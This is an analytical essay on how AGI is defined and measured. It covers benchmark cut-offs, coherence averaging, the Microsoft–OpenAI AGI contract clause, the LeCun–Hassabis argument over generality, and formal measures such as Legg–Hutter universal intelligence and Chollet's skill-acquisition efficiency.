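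The cut-off does depend on the choice of tests and the standard for passing them. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything in the tests, which is a higher standard than having a degree. Many graduates would presumably fall short, since the tests include calculus, art history and judging which of two notes is higher. The group also leaves some marking to judgment, so two examiners could give the same system different scores. The group excludes physical skills, and all its examples are in English.

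Lowering the cut-off from 100 to 80 could also move the date of AGI's arrival forward by about 20 months. The score rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, and at that pace, which nothing guarantees will continue, it would take about 20 months to rise from 80 to 100. Two people could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about when AGI arrived.

### Penalising uneven profiles

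Adding up points lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory storage, yet be seriously impaired by a form of amnesia. They add that developers can hide such a gap, for instance by feeding a model an enormous amount of text with every request so that it seems to remember. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

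Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the way of averaging instead. The method uses a family of averages:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here *s*₁ to *s*_n are the scores in *n* domains, and *p* controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more strongly. The limit at 0 is the geometric mean, and the value at −1 is the harmonic mean. If *p* keeps falling, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's final measure is the average of M_p over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

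Suppose one system scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another, while a second system scores 50 in both. Both have an ordinary average of 50. The geometric mean multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, so the uneven system gets √(90 × 10) = 30. Its harmonic mean is 2 ÷ (1/90 + 1/10) = 18, and its average over the whole range of *p* is about 31.5. The even system gets 50 on all of these measures.

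Applied to the ten domains, this measure cuts GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. (Fourati uses 58 for GPT-5 instead of the table's 57.) GPT-5 still leads, by an even larger ratio, but it no longer seems more than halfway to AGI. Fourati also applied the measure to four newer models' scores on 17 varied benchmarks and again found that systems with similar ordinary averages could differ sharply once uneven scores were penalized.

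The measure works poorly when a score is zero, because one zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are, and the harmonic mean can't be calculated. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the choice of number has a large effect. If GPT-5's zero for memory storage counts as 0.0001 out of 100, the ten scores in the table give a coherence score of about 23, close to Fourati's figure. If it counts as 1 out of 100, they give about 36. No practical test of memory could tell 0.0001 from 1, so much of the gap between 57 and 24 comes from a number chosen without any basis in the evidence.

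For the same reason, a modest improvement in the worst domain can greatly raise the coherence score. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 for memory storage and is otherwise identical. On the scores in the table, its ordinary average would be 60 instead of 57, while its coherence score would more than double, to about 54. Such a large increase makes sense if poor memory prevents a system from using its other abilities. The right penalty for unevenness depends on what the system is for. Poor memory may have this effect on a personal assistant who works with the same client for months, but it matters far less for a translator who deals with one document at a time.

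Fourati offers some support for the lower scores from other tests. GPT-5's lower score, 24, is closer than its higher one, 58, to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a later edition of the ARC-AGI puzzles. GPT-4's 7 is close to its 6 per cent on another difficult test. But anyone can lower the scores on a test by adding harder questions, so a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. Two near matches are therefore weak evidence that the measure is right.

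The choice of average, like the choice of weights, does not change the cut-off, because a system that scores 100 in every domain scores 100 on all of Fourati's averages. People can therefore agree on the cut-off while disagreeing about which average to use, and so about how much work remains to reach it.

### What a contract needs

For years, the definition of AGI mattered to Microsoft and OpenAI because it was part of their business agreement. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) explains that Microsoft could lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI.

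A cut-off works in a contract only if both sides can tell whether it has been reached and neither can move it alone. A cut-off set by OpenAI's own declaration met neither condition. OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by denying it, so an honest disagreement about the meaning of the word would have been hard to tell apart from a self-interested one.

The companies reportedly had a financial definition as well. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a report on documents that OpenAI gave to its investors. Under this definition, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems were capable of generating the total profits that investors including Microsoft were entitled to receive, about $100 billion. This is easier to apply than most definitions because profit is easier to measure than intelligence. But it is not entirely objective, because whether a system is *capable* of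 earning $100 billion is a forecast until it has done so.

Profit is also a poor guide to generality. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. A company might earn $100 billion from a program that only designs drugs, or give away a very general system and earn nothing. This would disqualify profit as a scientific definition, but it matters less in a contract between a company and its investors, who may care more about their return than about what produced it.

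Under new terms with Microsoft that OpenAI announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Until AGI arrived, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure would remain the only cloud service through which other companies' software could access the models. Microsoft (2025) added that the companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Its rights to use OpenAI's models and products no longer depended on AGI and would last through 2032, even for those that came after AGI.

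A panel removes the problem of self-interest, but its members still need a definition, and their choice could be expensive for OpenAI, which was paying Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue. In a year when OpenAI took in $30 billion, that share would be $6 billion. A panel that required the 99th percentile instead of the 50th might have delayed its verdict, and so prolonged the payments, by several years.

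The panel never had to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement, which they said would bring more certainty. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause has gone. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032, but other companies may now obtain one too, and it no longer matters how far the technology advances. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, with a cap on the total. PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal what actually changed* notes that these payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* describes as an apparent reference to the old clause. Nobody now decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI. Exame reports that the panel no longer has a role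 and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce reaching AGI.

The Decoder, citing the news site The Information, says the immediate cause of the change was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might break the existing contract. The vagueness of the term "AGI" may therefore not have been the main reason. The end of 2030, the end of 2032 and a maximum payment are as arbitrary as any definition of AGI, since none of them marks a change in the technology. But both companies can check whether a date has passed or the maximum has been paid, and neither can change the result by redefining a word.

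Governments face a similar problem when they write laws. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions of AGI is "simply impossible". But a law can specify the ability that makes a system dangerous without settling what AGI is, just as a drink-driving law doesn't need to settle what drunkenness is. Hendrycks and colleagues list several dangerous abilities that might arrive before or after AGI, including designing and producing a germ that could cause a pandemic, attacking power grids with multi-stage cyber campaigns, and doing all AI research without people. A law against engineered pandemics could refer to the first of these without mentioning AGI.

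Cut-offs may also become part of agreements between AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want the companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligent systems become, with safeguards in place before each further step. The proposal requires steps that all the companies would recognise, even if intelligence has no natural steps. The companies would need a common scale and a trusted judge, because a company close to a limit would have an incentive to dispute its position, just as OpenAI and Microsoft had an incentive to dispute whether AGI had arrived.

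### Claims that AGI has arrived

People who say AGI exists often use a lower cut-off than those who deny it. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models, including GPT-4, Bard, Llama 2 and Claude, were already AGIs. They treated generality as the essential property. The models could discuss a wide range of topics, perform many kinds of task, work in several languages, handle images as well as text, and do a new task after seeing a few examples or none.

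Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but reply that it must come with adequate performance. A model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably is not yet general enough in their sense. Their scheme still classes the same models as Emerging AGI, and they say that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition fits that level. Both sides accept that the models of 2023 were broad and unreliable. Their remaining disagreement is over how reliable a broad system must be before it can be called AGI without a qualifier such as "Emerging".

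The same generation of models fared differently under other definitions. Morris and colleagues placed OpenAI's own standard, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, at the Exceptional level, three levels above those models. GPT-4 earned 27 of the 100 points that Hendrycks and colleagues require for AGI. Researchers at Microsoft wrote of "sparks of AGI" in GPT-4, a phrase that suggests progress towards an unspecified cut-off.

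*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) proposes judging such announcements by testing a claim against each family of definitions separately. It considers a strong claim that AGI has arrived, one that uses a well-educated adult as the standard of comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same standard, but under their definition the claim fails for the systems they tested, because those systems did not match such a person in every domain. Two definitions can therefore use the same kind of person as the standard and still disagree, so they must also specify whether a system has to equal that person in everything, in most things or on average.

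*Definitional alignment* praises Hendrycks and colleagues for the precision of their standard but points out that they don't say whether a system may pass by only responding to prompts or must also act without them. An employee, unlike a student in an exam, has to notice what needs doing. A system that did everything in the tests when asked, and nothing otherwise, would score 100, but people could still disagree about whether to call it an AGI.

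## LeCun, Hassabis and the number of possible functions

Most proposed cut-offs for AGI compare machines with people, such as the median skilled worker or a well-educated adult. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who worked at Meta for 12 years, thinks people are the wrong standard because human intelligence is not general at all. He supports this by counting functions, so his argument also matters to the degree view. If the size of a function set measures generality, and the human set is a negligible part of what is possible, then people may have almost no generality.

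### A million nerve fibres

LeCun set out the argument in a 2019 interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, and called it a "quasi-mathematical demonstration". About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun treats each fibre as either active or inactive, so one eye's signal at any moment is a string of a million bits. Training someone's visual system to recognise certain signals, such as those produced by looking at a cat, means teaching it a Boolean function of a million inputs that returns 1 for those signals and 0 for all others.

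A million fibres can carry 2^1,000,000 different signals, a number with 301,030 digits, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions. (In the interview LeCun gave the number of functions as 2^1,000,000, which is really the number of signals. The slip works against him, since the correct figure is far larger.)

In 2019 LeCun said only that the visual cortex could compute a "tiny sliver" of these functions. In December 2025, during a public argument with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, he added an upper limit for the whole brain. He assumed 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and 32 bits to describe each one. That comes to 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so a brain has at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) possible settings. In each setting it computes one function of the signal, so it can compute at most that many functions.

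The same reasoning can be checked on a small device. A device that stores 10 bits has 1,024 settings. There are 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs, so the device can compute at most one in 64 of them. With five inputs there are about 4.3 billion functions, and it can compute at most about one in four million. In general, a device with *m* bits and *n* inputs can compute at most a fraction 2^(*m* − 2ⁿ) of the possible functions. For LeCun's brain and optic nerve, that fraction written as a decimal has about 3 × 10^301,029 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. LeCun concludes that humans are "ridiculously specialized".

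His argument doesn't depend on the accuracy of his figures for the brain. Recording which nerve cell each synapse leads to, as well as its strength, would take roughly another 37 bits per synapse. This would double the total without noticeably changing the share.

### The scrambled nerve

LeCun also describes a thought experiment in the interview. A surgeon cuts the optic nerve and inserts a device that reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. Signals from neighbouring points in the world now reach parts of the visual cortex that are far apart. LeCun says that even someone who had this operation in infancy would never learn to see as well as the rest of us, because cells in the visual cortex connect mainly to cells nearby. The cortex depends on neighbouring points being related, as they usually are in the real world.

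He reports no experiment that tested this, but the reasoning is plausible, and it is better evidence of specialisation than the count of possible functions. Scrambling changes the order of the inputs but not their number, so each function the brain could compute from the normal signal corresponds to exactly one it could compute from the scrambled signal. The number of functions would therefore stay the same, even though the person would see much worse.

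The thought experiment can also help us compare machines. Some neural networks for images connect each unit only to a small patch of neighbouring pixels, so scrambling the pixels would badly disrupt their learning. A network that connects every pixel to every unit, with random starting strengths, would learn as well from scrambled pictures as from normal ones. The second network is less specialised in this respect, though it will usually need more examples than the first to learn from normal pictures.

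### The same count for a much larger computer

LeCun applies his count to people. The calculations below extend it to other systems, and neither he nor Hassabis is their source.

A computer with 10^30 bits of memory would have about 300 trillion times as many as LeCun allows the brain. Its share of the functions would be at most 2^(10^30 − 2^1,000,000). If this share were written as a decimal, the number of zeros after the point would itself have 301,030 digits. The number of zeros for the brain's share is equally long, and the two numbers agree in roughly their first 301,000 digits. A thermostat's share would look much the same, and all three are practically zero.

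No realistic increase in memory helps, because a device that can compute *every* function of *n* inputs needs at least 2ⁿ bits, one for the answer to each possible signal. Each additional input doubles the memory needed.

| System | Stored bits | Most inputs for which it could compute every function |
|---|---|---|
| Small device | 10 | 3 |
| Brain, on LeCun's figures | 3.2 × 10^15 | 51 |
| Very large computer | 10^30 | 99 |
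| One bit for every atom in the observable universe | about 10^80 | 265 |
| Memory needed for the optic nerve | 2^1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

LeCun is right that people can compute only a negligible share of the functions of the optic nerve's signal, but the same is true of anything else that could exist. If "specialised" means this, the word applies equally to a person, a chess computer and a thermostat, and we would need another word for the difference between them. In the 2019 interview, LeCun starts to say that people are "only slightly more general than" something else, but the interviewer interrupts him. The share of possible functions could not have supported the comparison, however he meant to finish it, because that share is practically zero for both.

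### Why counting functions measures memory

The number of functions does differ between systems, so the degree theorist might use it instead of the share, but it grows too fast to measure generality. One more synapse would add 32 bits to LeCun's brain and multiply the upper limit by about 4.3 billion, but it would not make anyone billions of times more general.

Taking the logarithm gives a more sensible scale. If a system can compute N functions, its score is log₂ N, and each doubling of N adds one point. A system with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* settings, so its score can't be higher than *m*.

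A lookup table, which only stores an answer for each signal, reaches this limit without any skill. Four inputs can produce 16 signals, so a 16-bit table has one entry for each. The entries can hold any set of answers, so the table can compute all 65,536 functions and scores 16. A threshold unit with four inputs can compute only 1,882 functions, however precisely it stores its weights, and so scores about 10.9.

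We can do the same at the scale of a brain by picking 3.2 × 10^15 of the possible signals from the optic nerve, storing a random "yes" or "no" for each, and having the table answer "no" to every other signal. Changing any stored answer produces a different function, so the table can compute 2^(3.2 × 10^15) functions, the most that LeCun's brain could compute. The table therefore scores at least as well as the brain, even though its random entries wouldn't let it recognize a cat.

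Computing fewer functions can even be an advantage in learning. Suppose we want a device with four inputs to return 1 when at least two of them are 1. We give it ten examples: the four signals with a single 1, where the answer is 0, and the six with exactly two 1s, where the answer is 1. A threshold unit that gets these ten right must also get the other six right. No weight reaches the threshold alone but any two together do, so all the weights and the threshold must be positive. A signal with three or four 1s will therefore reach the threshold, and a signal with no 1s will not. A lookup table that stores the same ten answers could still have any of 64 combinations in its remaining six entries. The unit can generalise from ten examples because it cannot compute many of the functions that the table can.

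Counting also treats two functions as different if they give different answers to a single signal, even one that no eye will ever send. If an eye sends ten distinct signals a second for 80 years, it sends about 25 billion in a lifetime. A memory the size of LeCun's brain could store a 100-bit label and an answer for each, using less than a thousandth of its capacity. So for *any* of the 2^(2^1,000,000) functions, someone who knew the signals in advance could prepare a memory that answered correctly for a lifetime. By this count, the brain mostly lacks the correct answers to signals it will never receive. Its real difficulty is not knowing in advance which signals will come or what the answers are.

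### Heat and the limits of imagination

The interviewer in 2019 agreed that the brain wasn't perfectly general but found it impressively good at adjusting to new things. LeCun replied that we seem general to ourselves only because we can't imagine tasks outside our comprehension. For example, we can know the pressure and temperature of a container of gas and write equations that connect them, but they contain very few bits of information compared with the position and momentum of every molecule. Physicists call the missing information entropy, and we experience it as heat. LeCun thinks it's quite possible that the molecules move in highly structured ways that we are "just not wired to perceive".

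This is a fair warning against judging our generality by how general we feel. It is weaker evidence that human minds are peculiarly narrow, because much of the difficulty with the gas is again limited memory. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, and storing one bit about each would take nearly eight million brains of the size LeCun assumes. A machine with a brain's memory would also have to leave out almost all of this information, even if it thought in a completely different way.

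Leaving out the individual molecules may also be intelligent. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun describes intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, which requires deciding what to represent about reality. Someone who ignores the molecules and predicts the pressure has made that decision well.

### Hassabis's reply

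The exchange with Hassabis began with *EP20* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck released on 15 December. LeCun said there is "no such thing as general intelligence", since people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is specialised. He said "we suck" at chess, for example, because we don't have the memory or speed to search through the possible moves. He added that computers mastered calculus decades ago, while robots still couldn't do what any cat can.

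Hassabis responded on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a general system's architecture is, in theory, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", in the sense of a Turing machine, Turing's model of a computer with unlimited memory. In his view, human brains and foundation models, the large AI models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses, are approximate Turing machines. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

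Hassabis's distinction answers part of LeCun's argument. LeCun shows that a brain can't compute most functions with any of its possible settings. Hassabis can agree, because he claims only that the brain could compute any particular computable function if it had enough time and memory. Similarly, a phone can't hold every book in the world at once, but it may be able to display any one of them.

The difficulty is the word "enough". Hassabis describes what a brain could do if its memory kept growing for as long as a problem required, but no physical system has such a memory. Suppose someone reads out a string of random 0s and 1s once, and the listener has to repeat it. A Turing machine can do this for a string of any length. The brain in LeCun's argument must fail once the string is longer than 3.2 × 10^15 bits, and almost everyone would fail long before the hundredth digit. Pen and paper raise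 the limit, and a warehouse of hard drives raises it further, but neither removes it.

Hassabis's standard also fails to distinguish between systems. With unlimited time and memory, even Rule 110 can compute everything that a brain can, so nearly every programmable system fully meets the standard. LeCun's measure has the opposite problem, because every physical system scores practically nothing on it.

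Hassabis might answer that he said *learning*, which is more than computing. But even with unlimited time and memory, a learner can't learn everything computable from examples alone. For any program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and always predicts the next digit, we can build a string by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The string is computable, since this procedure computes it, but the program gets every digit wrong.

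Suppose a program predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, and predicts 1 if they are tied. It will get every digit wrong in the string 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, a pattern a child would notice. A better program could predict that string, but would fail in the same way on some other string. A teacher can avoid this problem by telling the learner the rule. Hassabis's claim is therefore safe only if the data can include instructions as well as examples, and it is then close to the claim that the system is programmable.

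Hassabis has better evidence than the comparison with Turing machines. He finds it amazing that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. He also thinks Magnus Carlsen, often called the best chess player ever, achieves incredible things with a finite memory and limited time for each move. No thermostat or chess program has a comparable record of achievement within real limits. But these achievements are mostly the work of many people using writing and tools over generations, so they are better evidence of what humans can do together than of what one brain can do alone.

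### Finite memory, time and attention

In a 2026 paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues deny that they have confused universal intelligence with general intelligence. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and take Hassabis's general intelligence to be the ability to adapt to any computable task, given time and resources. They say that people have neither. They also doubt that the brain is obviously equivalent to a Turing machine, even approximately, but their main answer doesn't depend on this. They argue that people can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems" because their memory, time and attention are finite, and that we feel general because we can't see our blind spots.

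They are right to insist on real limits, since two systems that could both do anything with unlimited resources may differ enormously in what they can do in a week. But they then return to the share of all possible functions. Limits on time and attention only make that share smaller for every system, and it is just as tiny for the specialised machines they recommend.

Their more specific examples are more informative. Some animals navigate by echolocation far better than people can, which is a real gap in human ability. Chess is a less convincing case. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Carlsen isn't objectively good at chess, because writing a program that plays much better isn't particularly hard. But people can learn the game and play it sensibly, so their weakness against computers reflects a limit on capability rather than generality.

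Goldfeder and colleagues also accuse their opponents of circular reasoning. People call humans general because an educated adult can do a wide range of things, or because a human can train for "any" job, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues say that in both cases people define generality by what humans do and then present humans as the best example of it. The complaint is fair if people judge generality by a list of tasks that contains only human jobs. It doesn't apply to someone who compares humans, octopuses and computers on a list of tasks chosen without any of them in mind, but such a list is hard to make.

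Goldfeder and colleagues propose a new goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, but a system that met it would also run on a finite machine and could learn only a negligible share of all functions. They don't count this against their goal, because outside the range of human tasks they require the system to learn only useful ones. Hassabis can restrict "general" in the same way, to tasks that people have some reason to care about. If he does, the 2^(2^1,000,000) functions of the optic nerve's signal no longer count against either position, and the two sides have to argue about which tasks belong on the list.

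## Which functions should count, and how much

If LeCun and Hassabis counted every possible function and gave each the same weight, they could avoid arguing about which tasks belong on the list, and nobody's preferences would affect the result. But no way of learning would then be better than any other.

### Equal weights and the no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose the mushrooms in a forest differ only in whether the cap is red or brown and whether the stem has a ring. Each of the four kinds may be safe or poisonous, so there are 16 possible rules about which ones to eat. A forager knows the truth about three kinds and has to guess about the fourth. Exactly two of the 16 rules fit what the forager knows, and they disagree about the fourth kind, so any guess is right under only one of them. There are eight possible combinations of safe and poisonous for the three known kinds, so every method of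 guessing is right under exactly 8 of the 16 rules.

The no-free-lunch theorem extends this result to any number of kinds and features. If every function has the same weight, all learning methods make the same average error on unseen cases. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar infers that nobody can define general learning without first choosing a task distribution, which sets how much each task counts.

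Foragers who tie when all rules count equally can score differently when some rules count more. Six of the 16 rules depend on at most one feature, such as "all mushrooms are safe" or "red caps are poisonous". Suppose we count each of these simple rules three times and each of the other ten once, for a total of 28. One forager follows a simple rule whenever one fits the known facts. He is right under all six simple rules and two of the others, so he scores (6 × 3 + 2)/28, or 71 per cent. Another forager always makes the opposite guess. She is right under the remaining eight rules, so she scores 8/28, or 29 per cent. Both would score 50 per cent if all the rules counted equally.

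The theorem therefore shows that a measure of learning has to favour some functions over others, not that all learners are equally good at dealing with real forests. The next problem is to find weights that aren't just somebody's preferences.

### Favouring simple environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies and chatbots. IQ was unsuitable because it only compares a person with other people, and machines have no stable population to compare against. They borrowed the use of rewards from animal experiments, where researchers can't explain the task to the subject. They note that an animal may still fail only because it hasn't worked out what the task is.

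Their measure covers every environment that a computer program can simulate. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In the form that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use, the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over all the environments ν. V(π, ν) is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards counting less than earlier ones. For example, suppose each reward counts half as much as the one before. An agent that earns nothing on its first step and the full reward on every later step then has a V of 0.5. Agents that learn quickly therefore score better than those that learn slowly.

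K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter find a similar preference for simplicity in human intelligence tests. In Raven's matrices, a person sees a sequence of shapes and chooses the one that comes next. Many patterns could explain the sequence, but the correct answer follows the simplest one.

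For example, an agent might play three games in which it presses a left or right button at each step and one of the two gives a reward. The rewarded button is always left in the first game, alternates in the second, and follows a fixed irregular sequence in the third. If the shortest programs for these games have 2, 4 and 6 bits, the games have weights of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64.

| Agent | Left always pays | Sides alternate | Irregular sequence | Weighted score |
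|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Knows only the irregular sequence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Looks for patterns | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

The agent that looks for patterns comes first, but the one that always presses left is close behind because it plays the most heavily weighted game perfectly. Under equal weights, the agent that looks for patterns would average 0.82, and the one that always presses left would tie for second with the agent that knows the irregular sequence, at 0.67.

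An environment with a short program is not necessarily easy or useful. A short program can simulate a perfect chess opponent, because it needs only the rules and an instruction to search through every game. A program that generates realistic pictures of cats would be much longer. If environments with shorter programs get more weight, holding the perfect opponent to a draw would count for far more than recognising cats, even though small children can recognise cats.

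AIXI, the mathematical ideal agent that considers every computable model of its surroundings, has the highest possible score on this measure. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start without any knowledge of our world. Google's self-driving system has a lot of that knowledge, but it scores lower because the measure includes infinitely many environments unrelated to driving, where it would do worse than AIXI.

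### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter's measure needs a reference machine, a particular universal computer that runs the programs. In the example with two buttons, suppose we choose a machine that has the irregular sequence built in, so that the game with that sequence now takes 2 bits and the game in which pressing left always earns the reward takes 6. The agent that knows only the irregular sequence then rises from last place to first, with a score of 0.29. The agent that looks for patterns gets 0.22, and the one that always presses left gets 0.17.

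The choice of machine matters more for a weighted score than for some other uses of Kolmogorov complexity. If a 1,000-bit program can translate from one machine's language to the other's, changing the machine raises no complexity by more than 1,000 bits. That is negligible when compressing a film of several billion bits, but it can change a weight in the score by a factor of 2^1,000.

As Leike and Hutter explain, the choice of machine also has a limited effect on a system that only predicts a sequence. Such a system sees the right answer after every guess, so it can correct a bad starting assumption, but an agent that acts sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. If it wrongly believes an action would be disastrous, it may never try it and so never learn that the belief was wrong.

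Leike and Hutter use this to build a "dogmatic" reference machine. Their construction works for any computable way of behaving, such as staying on the sofa. It uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent stays on the sofa but never gives any reward once it gets up. For any small number ε, they can choose a machine that gives this environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε) and all the normal possibilities together a probability of ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, these are about 91 and 9 per cent. AIXI then can't expect a reward of more than about 0.09 from getting up, so it stays on the sofa as long as it expects more than 0.1 there. Nothing that happens on the sofa can change the two probabilities, because the agent's experiences would be the same in either case until it gets up.

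AIXI can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the evaluator uses a different machine from AIXI's own. Any computable behavior can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine. Bennett cites this result when he calls the measure highly subjective.

One could object that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter admit that another of their examples is unnatural. That machine makes every action equally good for an agent that lives for *m* steps, but it has no programs of *m* bits or fewer. A definition of a natural machine might exclude such cases, but Leike and Hutter say that no such definition is in sight. Evaluators who all used ordinary programming languages might agree on many rankings, but they would be relying on a convention about languages, just as people who agree on weights for household tasks rely on a convention about housework.

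The inclusion order doesn't need weights. Applied to agents, it would rank one above another if the first got at least as much reward in every environment and more in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent ranks above any other in this way. If two agents act differently in some situation, with one pressing left and the other pressing right, then one environment leads to that situation and rewards only left, and another rewards only right. An environment could even display an instruction to press left and then reward the agent for pressing right. The inclusion order can therefore rank agents only after someone has excluded environments like these.

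### Why nobody can compute the score

Even after choosing a reference machine, an evaluator can't calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. We could extend it to go through all possible strings in order and print the first whose complexity is over a million bits. The extended program might be 11,000 bits long, but it would print a string that, by definition, no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

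*Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) concludes that nobody can use Legg and Hutter's definition to calculate an agent's intelligence in practice. Evaluators can approximate the score by testing an agent in a limited number of environments, but they still have to choose the machine that determines how much each environment counts.

In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) proposes replacing complexity with "weakness", a measure of how many tasks a model of the world can be used to complete. Weakness is computable if a finite set of statements describes the tasks. Bennett considers it objective because he treats the mind as part of its environment, with no separate machine to interpret its programs. But we still have to choose the statements, and the choice affects the count. For example, statements that distinguish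 shirts from socks allow for more folding tasks than statements that mention only clothes.

### Giving credit for learning

François Chollet would credit a system for what it learns rather than what it can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks. This efficiency depends on what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how hard it is to generalise from these to the new tasks. He treats skill as only the product of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited data could make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it could barely generalise.

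Suppose a Dane and a Japanese speaker each spend 100 hours learning Norwegian, after which the Dane scores 90 on a reading test and the Japanese speaker scores 60. If the Dane could already have scored 80 before the course, because Danish and Norwegian are so similar, then the Japanese speaker learned much more in the same time. An evaluator who looked only at the final scores would be right that the Dane reads Norwegian better, but would wrongly conclude that the Dane is also the better learner.

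This approach avoids a problem with counting functions, where a large table of stored answers scores as well as a brain. The table gets no credit for learning because it can't extend its answers to new cases. However, the approach also denies credit to a program that translates 100 languages but can't learn another, even though most people would consider that program fairly general. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

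Evaluators also have to choose how broad a range of tasks to test. Chollet recommends comparing general AI with human intelligence and testing systems that start from similar basic knowledge. This makes comparisons fairer, but it gives no weight to abilities outside the human range. His formal measure also depends on the choice of reference machine because it uses Kolmogorov complexity, as Bennett points out.

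Venkatasubramanian and colleagues at the company Maya Labs object that Chollet offers no practical way to measure the difficulty of generalising. They propose giving a system a task in English, such as finding and playing a video, and having it write a program for the task by connecting ready-made blocks. They score the program by comparing it with a reference program, and estimate a new task's difficulty by comparing its reference program with the most similar ones in the training data.

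This makes difficulty easy to calculate, but a correct program may lose marks for using different blocks from the reference program. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues reduce this problem by restricting the available blocks, so their estimates of difficulty depend on a particular library, much as Legg and Hutter's weights depend on a particular machine.

### Sorting tasks by difficulty

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest giving more weight to tasks that take fewer resources to solve. This differs from weighting tasks by the length of their descriptions, because perfect chess has a short description but takes enormous resources to play. Their separate measures of capability and generality also depend on difficulty. An agent counts as perfectly general if it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty and no tasks beyond it.

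If every agent were perfectly general in this sense, the inclusion order could rank them all. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 can also solve everything solved by an agent that stops at difficulty 3. Unranked pairs arise only because real agents fail at some easy problems and solve some harder ones.

To compare tests with different ranges of difficulty, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues converted generality to a scale from −1 to 1. An agent that succeeds only on the hardest problems scores −1, one that succeeds equally often at every level, like the savant who can solve half the problems at each, scores 0, and a perfectly general agent scores 1. They applied the scale to people, other animals and machines.

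| Test | Subjects | Mean generality | Correlation of generality with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the best route through a maze | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Completing a series of letters | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted pictures | People, macaques, neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering scents | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
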